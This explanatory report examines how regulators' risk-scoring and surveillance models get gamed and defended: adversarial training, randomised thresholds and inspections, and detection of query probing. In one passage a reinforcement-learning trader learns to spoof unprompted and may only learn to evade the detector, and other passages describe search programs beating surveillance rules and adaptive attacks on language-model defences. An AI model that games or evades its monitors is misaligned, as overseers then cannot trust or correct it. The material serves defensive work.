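The search in the second step depends on the type of model. For a neural network, software can calculate which small change would lower the score fastest. A random forest, such as the one in the SEC's Form ADV tool, changes its answer in jumps, so the simulated opponent has to search another way, such as by trial and error.

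In the earlier example, a limit of 10 points would give the same threshold of 40. But strategic classification predicts that a firm whose true score is 70 will report honestly, because getting below 40 would cost it more than escaping is worth. Adversarial training assumes that the firm will fake 10 points anyway. This assumption is too cautious about some parties, but the regulator doesn't have to estimate what escaping is worth to each of them.

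### Detectors trained on simulated opponents

Market supervisors have another reason to simulate their opponents. Public trading data do not show which orders came from the same trader, so they contain few usable examples of spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them). In a simulation, researchers know who placed every order and why.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) wrote a program that spoofs a simulated market and trained neural networks to recognise sequences of 20 of its actions. The network Byrd chose as the detector missed one of roughly 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about half a million others. It needed only the sequence in which a trader placed and cancelled orders, and whether each order was to buy or sell.

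Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a trader trained by reinforcement learning. It was rewarded only for profit, but it could place orders slightly below the market price and cancel them. It learned to spoof without being told to, and the detector's output, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.76 on its behaviour. When Byrd reduced the trader's reward in proportion to that output, the average fell to 0.07. A variant that steered the trader's choice of actions, rather than reducing its reward, lowered the average to 0.04.

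Byrd's aim was to help honest firms avoid spoofing by accident. But a dishonest firm with a copy of a regulator's detector could use the same training to avoid detection, and the results don't clearly show whether the guided traders stopped spoofing or only stopped being caught. They still made about $20,000 a day, compared with about $400 for a trader that had no means of spoofing. Some of the simulated high-frequency traders lost about $84,000 on average when the guided traders were in the market, compared with less than $2,000 when the trader that couldn't spoof was there instead. Some of the guided traders' extra profit may be legitimate and come from more flexible trading. It could also come from manipulation that the detector didn't recognise, since Byrd counts as spoofing only what the detector flags, and acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises.

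Byrd did not retrain the detector on the new traders, a step that Wang and Wellman (2020) added in *Market Manipulation*. In their system, one network disguises spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of continuously offering to buy and sell. Another network tries to tell the disguised orders from real market making, and each learns from the other's successes. Wang and Wellman use a simulated market to check whether the disguised orders still move prices. Without that check, the first network could evade detection by producing orders that no longer manipulate the market, and the detector would learn to flag harmless trading.

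Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) applied a similar idea to tax in *Detecting Tax Evasion*. They represented a scheme as a series of transactions and an audit policy as a score sheet that gives points to events an auditor can observe. A computer kept the schemes that saved the most tax for the fewest points, combined and altered them at random, and did the same with the score sheets that best identified such schemes. Over many rounds, the score sheets repeatedly got better at identifying one type of scheme, and other types then replaced it.

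A tax authority could run the simulation on a proposed audit policy to see in advance which schemes it would encourage. The cycles are also a reason to keep old schemes in the training data after they have disappeared. Björkegren and colleagues similarly point out that retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, can dampen the swings.

### A search for gaps in surveillance

A detector's score on examples from its own training simulation does little to predict how well it would do against someone looking for gaps. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TradeGauntlet*. They built a simulated market in which displayed orders move prices, and wrote fixed rules that raise an alert when a trader's orders match certain suspicious patterns. A search program then looked for ways to profit from misleading orders without triggering an alert.

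The search was simple. It tried 40 random versions of one general strategy, which splits a misleading display into several orders, and then tried 40 small adjustments, keeping those that helped. The researchers ran 24 such searches under different market conditions and trading limits, and tested the best version from each in 100 new sessions. The fixed rules raised no alert in any of these 2,400 sessions. In one setting, where a hand-written version of the strategy had caused an alert in every session, the version found by the search avoided alerts and kept 81% of the gain.

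The researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to do the searching. It declined in all 240 rounds, but its refusals don't prevent a party from using the much simpler search program.

They then tried two other detectors. One divided the number of orders and cancellations by the number of completed trades. The other was a simple statistical model trained on random versions of the same strategy and on a few legitimate traders.

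| | Searched sessions caught | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other legitimate sessions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders-to-trades ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The learned detector caught everything, but it wrongly flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. A session lasts about 12 minutes, so one honest firm would cause about five false alerts in a 6.5-hour trading day. The supervisor could set a higher threshold for known market makers. But Wang and Wellman's simulated spoofer learned to disguise its activity as market making, and a registered market maker could also be spoofing.

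In a harder test, Nandi and colleagues ran a search for strategies that could avoid all three detectors at once, and every strategy it tried set off at least one alert. This is better evidence than the perfect score, because the opponent was reacting to the detectors. But every strategy available to the search made its real trades by accepting a price already on offer, while the legitimate traders mostly waited for others to accept theirs. The learned detector gave this difference the most weight. The researchers warn that a strategy that traded differently could weaken the signal, and they did not test one.

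*TradeGauntlet* is a preprint and all its trading is simulated, so its figures are not estimates of accuracy in real markets. In most settings, the searched strategies lost money overall because trading cost more than they gained from moving prices.

The opponent in these tests also had an unrealistic advantage, since it could practise against the same rules and in the same market that the researchers would use to test it. When the researchers replayed some of the strategies on real price movements from 2012, the ones found without trading limits caused alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. When they repeated the search on real prices, the new strategies caused alerts in three or four periods, though in one setting they lost about 70% of the gain. An opponent that practises on a surrogate therefore needs a realistic one, which is harder to build if the regulator keeps its data and model private.

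### Where the protection stops

Training protects a model only against the kinds of alteration that its developers imagined. If A(x) includes moving costs between headings but not moving them to a new subsidiary, a firm may be able to fool the trained model with a subsidiary as easily as before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero success for attackers.

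A regulator could try to prepare for every manipulation by making A(x) very large. But if the simulated opponent can turn any dishonest return into an ordinary honest one, the model can catch altered returns only by flagging honest ones too. Even modest protection may reduce accuracy when nobody games the model. In Nairobi the expected loss of accuracy was small, at 8 cents on an error of $3.66, while in *TradeGauntlet* the loss took the form of false alerts. A regulator has to weigh this loss against how much gaming it faces, which it often doesn't know.

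Lunghi and colleagues' warning that attacks on images do not transfer easily to payments also applies to training. If a tax authority let every line of a return change slightly and independently, as image methods typically do with pixels, the simulated attacks would include totals that don't add up and negative sales. Filing software would reject such returns, so training on them would make the model less accurate in order to protect it against returns that nobody can submit. The model would still miss large changes that are easy to make, such as moving an entire cost from one heading to another.

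A better simulated opponent would follow the filing rules. It would recalculate the totals after every change, leave unchanged any figure that an employer or bank reports separately, and move costs freely between headings that an honest business might also use. Tax inspectors know these rules better than machine-learning staff do, so they should help to define A(x).

None of this training helps if the supposedly correct answers are wrong, because somebody has poisoned the data or past auditors missed a scheme.

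Finally, a regulator should not let the same people build the detector and the opponent that tests it. Nandi and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, because their strategies, labels and detectors all came from one development process. A separate team, perhaps including former tax advisers or traders, could look for ways past the model before the regulator uses it. The regulator can then train the model on some of the team's successful attempts and keep the rest for testing. If it trains on all of them, it will have no independent way to tell whether the model has learned anything general.

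## When does randomising thresholds or inspections help?

Even if a model is hard to fool, a party may learn its threshold and stay just below it. Keeping the threshold secret only delays this, and changing it slightly gives little protection. A regulator can instead make part of the decision random, so that a party can learn the odds from past decisions but can't predict the next result.

Regulators can randomise in several ways. They can draw the threshold from a range, so that parties whose scores fall near it can't be sure whether they will be selected. They can add random inspections to the ones their model selects, so that even a party with a very low score may be inspected. Or they can keep several models and apply one at random, which makes studying only one of them less useful.

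### A threshold drawn from a range

Suppose a score measures misconduct accurately. A firm gains 1 for each point of misconduct, up to 60 points, and pays a fixed penalty F if the regulator flags it. If the firm knows the threshold is 50, it stops just below 50 and gains almost 50. Going to 60 would leave it with 45 if F is 15, or 30 if F is 30.

Now the regulator draws the threshold from the range 40 to 60, with every value equally likely, and the firm knows the range but not the draw. If the firm chooses a level of misconduct x within the range, it can expect to end up with

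x − F · (x − 40)/20

Each extra point earns the firm 1 and adds F/20 to its expected penalty. If F is 30, each point adds 1.5 to the expected penalty, so the firm drops back to 40. If F is 15, each point adds only 0.75, so the firm goes up to 60. It is then certain to pay the penalty, but it keeps 45, compared with 40 at the bottom of the range.

| | Penalty of 15 | Penalty of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
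| Known threshold of 50 | Stops just below 50 | Stops just below 50 |
| Threshold drawn from 40 to 60 | Goes to 60 | Retreats to 40 |

The break-even penalty is 20, the width of the range. Above that, randomising reduces misconduct by 10 points. Between 10 and 20, randomising increases it by 10 points, and the regulator might not notice, because it would now flag the firm every time and its enforcement figures would improve. Below 10, randomising makes no difference, because the firm goes to 60 even when it knows that the threshold is 50.

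In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can make firms comply too much or too little. They recommend setting a fixed fine equal to the harm from one more unit of misconduct divided by the extra chance of punishment it brings. For example, if each extra unit does harm of 1 and raises the chance of punishment by 1/20, the fine should be 1 ÷ 1/20, or 20.

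If a regulator can't raise its penalties, it can narrow the range of possible thresholds. With a penalty of 15 and a range of 46 to 54, the firm drops back to 46, because going to 60 would leave it with only 45 after the penalty. The bottom of the range has to be above 60 − F, where F is the penalty, or the firm will do better by ignoring the threshold.

Many penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence. Suppose the firm pays M for every point above the threshold instead of a fixed sum. If M is at least 1, the firm's best choice under the 40-to-60 draw is 40 + 20/M, which is about 53 if M is 1.5, 50 if M is 2 and 45 if M is 4. With a known threshold of 50, any M above 1 would stop the firm at 50, so randomising helps only if M is above 2. As M rises, the firm's choice falls gradually instead of jumping from one end of the range to the other, as it did with the fixed sum. It never reaches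 40, because the penalty for a small excess is so low.

### How often should the regulator draw?

A firm at 55 points passes if the threshold is above 55, which happens in one draw out of four. If the regulator draws a new threshold each time the firm resubmits, and the firm loses nothing by failing, it has a 68% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.75⁴) and a 94% chance in ten. The firm can therefore expect to pass by resubmitting repeatedly, without learning anything about the model.

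To stop a party from resubmitting until it gets a lenient threshold, a regulator can make one secret draw per party and period and apply it to everything the party submits in that period. Staff can store the number, or software can recalculate it from a secret key, the party's registration number and the year. Companies under common control should share a draw. Otherwise a group with four subsidiaries could submit the same thing four times and get a separate draw each time.

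Keeping the draw fixed creates a different risk, because a firm can find its threshold with a few well-chosen filings. This hardly matters for an annual tax return, since the next draw comes before the next filing. But a market supervisor that draws a threshold each day and responds to orders within minutes would reveal that threshold by midday. It could instead score orders throughout the day but wait until the market closes to act on alerts.

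The regulator also has to decide whether to draw one random threshold for all parties or a separate one for each. A common threshold is easier to defend as fair, but an adviser with thousands of clients could work it out from the clients' results. With separate thresholds, pooling those results reveals only the range they are drawn from, which the regulator may have published anyway.

Drawing a new random threshold each year does no harm if every failure carries the full penalty. If that penalty is 30, a firm that always stays at 55 averages 32.5 a year, less than the 40 it could have had safely.

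### When the firm can fake its score

So far the firm has responded by changing its conduct, but many firms will try to change only their score. In the earlier example, avoiding an audit was worth $10,000, faking a lower score cost $1,000 a point, and the firms scoring 50 or above had underpaid their tax. A public threshold of 40 caught all the underpayers, but 100 honest firms with scores between 40 and 50 spent about $500,000 in total to avoid audits.

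Suppose the regulator instead draws the threshold at random from the range 45 to 55. A firm in that range that fakes one point improves its chance of escaping an audit by ten percentage points, which is worth $1,000, exactly what the point costs. With a slightly wider range, no firm would have a reason to fake. But the regulator will make some mistakes near 50. If there are ten firms at every point, it will on average audit 12 or 13 honest firms with scores just under 50 and miss as many underpayers just above it. Whether this is better than the fixed threshold of 40 depends on how the regulator weighs those mistakes against the money that honest firms would otherwise waste.

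*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proves a general version of this for models with a single score. It defines a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what deserving parties spend on altering their reports. Under certain assumptions about the cost of faking, there is always a most efficient rule in which the chance of a good result rises so gradually with the score that nobody gains by faking. The less faking costs, the more gradual the rule has to be, and the more mistakes it makes. In the tax example, if firms can fake for $500 a point, the range has to be 20 points wide, and the expected number of mistakes doubles.

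If a regulator cares only about accuracy, a stricter fixed threshold is often enough, but randomising can improve accuracy when no stricter threshold is available. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, restated here for audits, half of all parties are dishonest. Their reports look suspicious unless they disguise them, which costs half of what escaping an audit is worth. If the regulator audits every suspicious report, all the dishonest parties disguise theirs and escape, so only half of its decisions are right. If it audits each suspicious report with a 50% chance, a disguise costs as much as it gains, so the dishonest parties don't use one. The regulator then catches half of them and audits no honest party, so 75% of its decisions are right.

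### Sticking to the odds

Randomising works only if the regulator sticks to the rule it announced. Once the dishonest parties have filed undisguised reports, the regulator can identify them and would be right every time if it audited them all. But parties that expected this would disguise their reports, and the regulator would again be right only 50% of the time. Braverman and Garg prove that the regulator has the same incentive to abandon any randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule.

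Getting staff to follow randomly drawn thresholds would be a real problem in an enforcement agency. An investigator with a suspicious file that scored 58 will not want to close it because the computer drew a threshold of 59. The agency can make it harder for staff to ignore the draws by having software generate them and lodging them with an outside auditor before any filings arrive. The auditor can later compare the draws with the decisions.

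Braverman and Garg suggest making the regulator's information noisier instead, because it is easier to restrict what an official sees than to stop the official from using it. For example, a tax authority could score a firm on a small random sample of its invoices, so a firm that doctored some of them could not be sure they would be sampled. In some of their examples, noise makes the model more accurate and its treatment of two groups more equal when one group can fake more easily than the other. But if nobody is gaming the model, noise can only make it less accurate.

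### Choosing by chance among several models

Randomising a rule is equivalent to publishing a list of fixed rules and picking one at random after everybody has filed. Drawing a threshold from a range therefore amounts to choosing among models that differ only in their thresholds. Randomising can help the regulator more if the models also use different inputs.

Suppose escaping detection is worth $10,000 to a firm and fooling a model costs it $4,000. Against a single model, the firm gains $6,000 by faking its report. If the regulator instead picks one of three models at random, and each needs a separate $4,000 alteration, then each alteration adds only a one-in-three chance of escape, worth about $3,300. Fooling all three would guarantee escape but cost $12,000, so the firm does better by filing honestly.

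If each alteration costs only $3,000, however, the firm can fool all three models for $9,000 and still gain $1,000. It has then falsified three parts of its report instead of one, so the regulator would have been better off with a single model. If one alteration fools all three models, choosing among them at random adds no protection. Models trained on the same past cases with the same inputs are likely to share such weaknesses.

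A regulator could also run every model on every filing, as Nandi and colleagues did with their three detectors. But each extra model adds false alerts, while picking one model at random keeps the number of cases close to what a single model produces. Running everything is easier when the result is an amount rather than an alert, as with the Federal Reserve's two market shocks for trading banks.

### Deciding whom to inspect

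Game theorists have studied a similar problem for inspections and patrols. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, describe the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender has many targets to protect and too few people to protect them all. The defender moves first by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities with which it will cover each target. The adversary learns these probabilities, perhaps by watching for a while, but not where the defender will be on a particular day. It then chooses the target with the highest expected gain:

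c · (result if the target is covered) + (1 − c) · (result if it is not)

Here c is the probability that the defender covers the target. Suppose a tax authority has one team of inspectors and two industries to watch. The promoter of an illegal tax scheme would make $9 million in construction or $3 million in retail if the team is inspecting the other industry, and would lose $3 million if the team is inspecting the industry the promoter chose.

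If the team always watches construction, the promoter goes into retail and makes $3 million. If the authority tosses a coin to decide which industry to watch, the promoter goes into construction and makes $3 million on average. But if the team watches construction two-thirds of the time and retail one-third, the promoter makes an average of only $1 million in either industry. Choosing at random is therefore not enough, since equal odds do no better here than always watching construction. The authority does best with odds that make both industries equally unattractive to the promoter.

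The regulator can also publish these odds, since the calculation already assumes that the promoter knows them. But it needs to know what each target is worth to the adversary. Police at Los Angeles International Airport started using this method in 2007, with values that the researchers obtained from security experts. A tax authority could base its estimates on schemes it has already uncovered, though these may not resemble the ones it has missed.

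### When parties can test a profile

When an authority uses risk scores to choose whom to inspect, parties may be able to find out how it classifies them. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, raised this problem for the computer system that US airports then used to select passengers for a closer search. They argued that a group could make trial trips to learn which of its members the system didn't select, and rely on those members later. After that, only random searches would still threaten the group.

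An authority that uses a risk profile can be worse off than one without a profile if firms can work out which of them it rarely selects. Suppose the authority can audit eight of 100 firms. If it chooses all eight at random, every firm faces an 8% risk of audit. If it uses a model to choose six and draws the other two at random from the remaining 94, a firm that knows the model won't select it faces a risk of only about 2%. A corporate group could then move its doubtful transactions into a subsidiary that the model hasn't selected for years.

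Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that this argument depends on strong assumptions. The group must have an unlimited supply of members, the system must rate each one independently, and the ratings must stay the same between the trial and the real attempt. They add that testing can discourage an attacker. In their example, a basic search stops 20% of attempts and a closer search stops 85%. The system has a 60% chance of choosing the attacker for the closer search, and the attacker will not go ahead with less than a 25% chance of success.

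An attacker who doesn't test the system succeeds 41% of the time. One who tests it first gives up on learning that a closer search awaits, which lowers the success rate to 32%. But this result depends on group size. With the same figures and two members whom the system rates independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one won't face a closer search, and the chance of success rises to 51%. Companies with many subsidiaries and advisers with many clients are more like the larger group, while a small firm that knows it is on the audit list may just comply.

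Martonosi and Barnett conclude that improving the basic search everybody goes through may be worth more than improving the profile. On their figures, raising the basic search's detection rate by ten percentage points would stop ten more attempts in 100, provided the closer search improved by as much. Raising the profile's chance of picking out the attacker by ten percentage points would stop only six or seven more. The tax equivalent of a basic search is an automatic check of every return against other parties' records.

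The case for profiling is very strong when parties can't adapt. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* estimated how many farms inspectors would have to visit after an epidemic to have a 95% chance of detecting any remaining disease. They would need 945 visits if they chose farms randomly, but only 184 if they had perfect information about each farm's risk. Targeting still did better than random selection when they knew the risk for only a fifth of the farms. Giving up the model altogether would therefore waste many inspections, so an authority should do it only if most of the parties it cares about can test the profile.

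According to ASIS International's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective Study Says* (2009), the computer scientist William Press calculated that screening people in proportion to their risk is no more effective than screening at random. He recommended a middle course, screening in proportion to the square root of the risk, so that someone nine times as likely to be guilty is checked three times as often.

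Suppose one of ten firms is guilty, and firm A is nine times as likely to be guilty as each of the others. For each check, the authority picks at random from all ten firms, including those it has checked before. If every firm is equally likely to be picked, the authority needs ten checks on average to find the culprit. It also needs ten if it picks firms with probability proportional to their risk, because it keeps rechecking A even when A is innocent. If the probability is proportional to the square root of the risk, it needs eight. This advantage disappears if the authority keeps track of which firms it has cleared, as a tax authority normally would within a year. Square-root odds are more relevant to repeated spot checks, where inspectors start afresh each time.

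### When should a regulator announce what it will check?

Announcing what will be checked sometimes works better than surprise. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school exams with police trying to deter speeding, and finds that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. When students find learning hard, teachers should announce exactly what will be on the test.

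Suppose the police can watch one of ten stretches of road, and the fine for speeding is $100. If they keep the location secret, the expected fine for speeding on each stretch is $10. A driver who gains $5 a stretch from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, but one who gains $20 will speed everywhere. If the police announce the location, both drivers will obey the limit there and speed on the other nine stretches. Compared with an announcement, secrecy therefore prevents more speeding by the $5 driver but less by the $20 driver.

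A supervisor with few inspectors and low fines is in the same position as the police facing the $20 driver. It may get more compliance by announcing that this year it will check how firms protect clients' money than by threatening to check everything. But compliance on the announced item has to be valuable in itself, as it is with protecting clients' money. Clean air on one day in six, as near the US pollution monitors, isn't worth much if the air is dirtier on the other five.

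The police can do better still by watching only four stretches, each for a quarter of the time, and telling drivers which four. The expected fine there would be $25, so even the $20 driver would obey on four stretches instead of one. If the police chose the four at random each month, no stretch would be permanently unwatched. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime, and reports empirical support for several implications of the theory. A tax authority could likewise pick one trade at random each year, announce it, and audit it heavily.

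### What field tests have measured

The security games have been in use for years, but most of the evidence that they work is indirect. Perrault and colleagues report that Los Angeles airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they adopted randomised patrols, and kept the system for ten years. The US Coast Guard found its patrols less predictable, and reported more illicit activity in port with no extra resources. These results are encouraging, but neither comes from a controlled comparison, so the rise in seizures could also mean that more people were carrying guns and drugs.

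The best test took place on the Los Angeles Metro, where officers check passengers' tickets. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes it as the only one of these systems "truly evaluated in the field". The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies interrupted the officers, who then could not follow the rest of the plan. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that allows for such interruptions. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers caught significantly more fare evaders with the new schedules than with the alternative.

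What the trial shows depends on the alternative it tested against, which the sources describe differently. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) refers to "static methods", but *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes a random scheduler supplemented by officers' knowledge of the situation at the time. If the second description is right, both methods used chance, and the trial supports weighting the odds carefully more than it supports randomness itself. The trial also counted how many people the officers caught, a number that would eventually fall if deterrence worked.

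None of these deployments involved audits of firms or taxpayers, so they are weak evidence that random audits deter misconduct. Simple arithmetic suggests that a low rate of random audits would not deter a firm that thinks only about money. Suppose an audit always finds hidden income, and the firm then has to pay the missing tax plus a penalty of the same amount. Each dollar of tax evaded saves a dollar if no audit comes and costs an extra dollar if one does, so evasion pays until the chance of an audit reaches 50%. At 2%, the penalty would have to be 49 times the tax. Random audits at realistic rates must therefore rely on people who overestimate the risk, fear the disgrace or would mostly have been honest anyway. (They also give the authority clean data, which may justify them even if they deter nobody.)

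A tax authority could measure how much the threat of an audit deters firms by telling a randomly chosen half of them that their chance of an audit has risen to 20%, auditing that share of them, and comparing what the two halves report. Comparing randomly audited firms with unaudited ones afterwards would show only how an audit changes the firms that go through it, not how the threat affects the others.

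### What it costs to leave decisions to chance

A randomised threshold can treat similar cases differently. Two firms that both score 52 may draw thresholds of 48 and 57, and only one of them will be investigated. Braverman and Garg mention that the law may forbid this in some settings. Drawing a single threshold for all firms each year avoids the problem within that year, though two firms with the same score in different years could still get different results.

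Randomising also hurts some honest firms. An honest firm that scores 45 is safe under a fixed threshold of 50, but if the regulator draws the threshold at random from 40 to 60, the firm has a 25% chance of a false alert. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) argues that more uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when larger deviations make enforcement more likely. Regulators that use risk scores enforce in this way. Random inspections impose a smaller burden on each firm but spread it over all of them, and most inspections will find nothing wrong.

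Randomising also makes decisions harder to explain. An official who audits a firm because of its high score can point to the entries that raised the score, but has nothing similar to point to when the computer picked the firm by chance. However, after using a randomly drawn threshold, the regulator can tell the firm its score, the range and the threshold without helping anyone beat next year's threshold, as long as the next draw is independent. A regulator with a secret fixed threshold can't give that explanation without revealing the threshold.

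## Can a regulator tell when its model is being probed?

A party that wants to find a fixed threshold usually has to probe for it, and the regulator receives every submission the party makes. The regulator can therefore store these submissions and check them for signs that somebody is testing its model.

### Where a model gives answers

Electronic filing systems check a return when it arrives and reject it almost at once if, for example, the totals don't add up. The IRS also rejects some fraudulent e-filed returns at this stage, according to Accounting Today's *IRS detecting and stopping more ID theft on tax returns*. A licensing portal may show within minutes whether an application needs manual review. A pre-clearance tool lets a firm ask in advance whether a planned transaction is acceptable, and the firm may be able to try several versions.

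Audits give taxpayers much slower and vaguer feedback on how the model scored them. A taxpayer who hears nothing for a year may have scored below the threshold, or the auditors may not have reached the file yet. One who is audited can't be sure that the score was the reason.

Regulators can separate checks that give filers immediate results from those that give delayed ones. A filing system can point out an arithmetic mistake immediately, which helps honest filers and reveals nothing about audits. If it also immediately rejected every return with a high risk score, anybody with filing software could find the threshold within hours.

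### How many answers does it take?

Suppose a model looks only at the expenses a filer claims, and the threshold lies somewhere between $0 and $100,000. A filer who wants to locate it to within $100 starts by claiming $50,000. If the claim leads to an audit, the threshold is in the lower half of the range, and if it doesn't, the threshold is in the upper half. The filer puts the next claim in the middle of the remaining half and carries on. After n answers the remaining range is

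100,000 / 2ⁿ

Ten answers narrow it to a range about $98 wide. Getting those answers takes a few minutes through a portal, but ten years at one tax return a year.

Ten filers who pool their results need only three years. Each year they spread their claims evenly over the remaining range, dividing it into 11 parts. After three years, the range has narrowed to $100,000/11³, or about $75.

| Filers who pool results | Years needed | Returns used |
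| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Pooling results across filers saves time but requires more returns, because people filing in the same year can't use each other's results to choose their claims. An accounting firm with thousands of clients may not need to arrange any test claims, since its clients' honest claims are already spread over much of the range.

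This arithmetic assumes that the threshold stays fixed, that filers can see the outcome, and that the outcome depends only on the threshold. A regulator can break each assumption. If it draws a new threshold every year, a ten-year search is useless. If it runs its checks without telling the filer, there is no answer to learn from. And if chance overturns some decisions, the filer needs more answers, because each is worth only 1 − H(e) of a reliable one. Here e is the share of misleading answers and

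H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

The filer needs at least 19 answers on average if 10% of them are misleading, and about 84 if 30% are. But each misleading answer is also a wrong decision, so a regulator can't give many.

Real models have more than one input, so an opponent may have to repeat the search in several directions. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make this harder by training many small models on different sets of inputs and using a random few for each query. On synthetic data, this increased the number of queries a simulated opponent needed.

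### Comparing submissions with earlier ones

Most methods for detecting probing come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker repeatedly makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. This typically takes thousands of queries, most of which look alike. Stateful detection uses that similarity. As *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains, the defender stores past queries, compares each new query with them, and rejects it or bans the account if it is too similar.

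Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the approach. Their detector works like this:

1. Save each account's queries for a limited time.
2. Convert every image into a short list of numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar images similar numbers.
3. For each new query, find the 50 most similar saved ones and calculate the average distance to them.
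4. Raise an alert if that distance is below a limit, set so that only 0.1% of ordinary images would cause one.
5. Ban the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alert.

Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but they caused an average of 288 and 6,377 alerts. An attacker who loses an account at every alert would need about that many accounts. The best attack that Chen and colleagues designed to avoid their detector still caused 97 alerts. Whether that deters anyone depends on the price of an account. If an account with the regulator is a registered company that costs $100 to set up, 97 of them cost $9,700, which is very little for a firm with millions at stake.

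*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. The detector first rounds the values in an image so that tiny changes disappear. It then cuts the image into overlapping pieces and uses a one-way function, combined with a secret value, to turn each piece into a code. Fifty of these codes form the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint, the system raises an alert.

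The Blacklight detector caught every run of the five attacks used to test it. It usually needed seven queries or fewer, though one attack took an average of up to 48 queries to detect. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images triggered an alert. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' detector, partly because that detector clears its records after each alert.

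Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who stops after every rejection and waits for Blacklight to clear its records. If Blacklight clears them daily, the fastest attack takes about three years. A tax authority keeps returns for much longer than a day, so waiting would help an attacker even less.

Neither detector would suit tax returns without major changes. Chen and colleagues' detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alert, but the search for the expenses threshold took only ten. Blacklight can react to the second query because it looks for queries that closely match. Two ordinary photographs almost never do, but an honest firm's return often looks much like last year's, so Blacklight could flag honest firms.

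### Do the queries look natural?

*PRADA* (2018) tries to detect opponents who are copying a whole model. It measures how far each of a client's queries is from that client's most similar earlier query with the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An opponent copying the model often generates queries at deliberately chosen distances from one another, so some distances occur far too often to fit the curve. Once it has about 100 distances, PRADA uses a standard statistical test to check how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alert if the fit is too poor.

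In tests on handwritten digits, PRADA detected two kinds of copying after 120 to 140 queries, and a slower kind after 5,560. With traffic signs, it needed at least 430 queries and missed one attack at some settings. False alerts ranged from none to 0.6% of batches of 50 queries. But the setting that detected this attack caused many false alerts when an honest client sent a series of pictures of the same sign, as a car approaching the sign would.

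An opponent who knew the detection method could hide useful queries among meaningless ones, but would need roughly three to ten meaningless queries for every useful one. That might be easy on a free portal, but very difficult if every query is a tax return.

A regulator could use a simpler check and look for applicants who keep submitting forms after the portal has accepted one. An honest applicant whose form is rejected will correct it, resubmit it and stop once the portal accepts it. Somebody searching for the model's threshold will carry on, often with a more suspicious version, and make smaller changes each time. The regulator would need only a few submissions to see this pattern, but the check would also flag some honest firms that are comparing different plans.

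### What has happened to these detectors since

Researchers have since evaded several published stateful defences, including Blacklight, so the detection rates above describe performance against the attacks known at the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that the underlying weakness is comparing queries in pairs, because harmless queries are sometimes similar and an adaptive adversary can make each pair just different enough to avoid detection. Its method examines the history of queries instead.

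Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *D-ADD* that the detector PRADA can barely distinguish an honest client from one who copies a model using natural pictures. They also point out that some honest users' queries are less like the training data than an attacker's. Their own detector therefore judges an account by a series of recent queries.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that relies on the fact that an opponent chooses each query in response to earlier answers. The detector groups similar queries, using secret randomness so that an opponent can't predict which ones will match. It then checks whether the model's outputs for a group depend on earlier outputs. A security camera also produces many similar pictures, but the model's outputs for them shouldn't show this pattern. In the paper's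 tests, the detector caught all the attacks with a false alert rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

Even much lower false-alarm rates can overwhelm a regulator. Suppose a tax authority receives 10 million returns and 100 of them are probes. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 10,000 false alerts, so about 99 out of 100 alerts will be false. Such a detector would be more useful at a portal where honest people rarely make more than a few submissions.

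### Limiting, delaying and coarsening answers

A regulator can make probing harder without detecting anyone. If a portal allows three checks a week, finding the expenses threshold takes four weeks instead of a few minutes. Companies under common control should share one limit, just as they should share one randomly drawn threshold.

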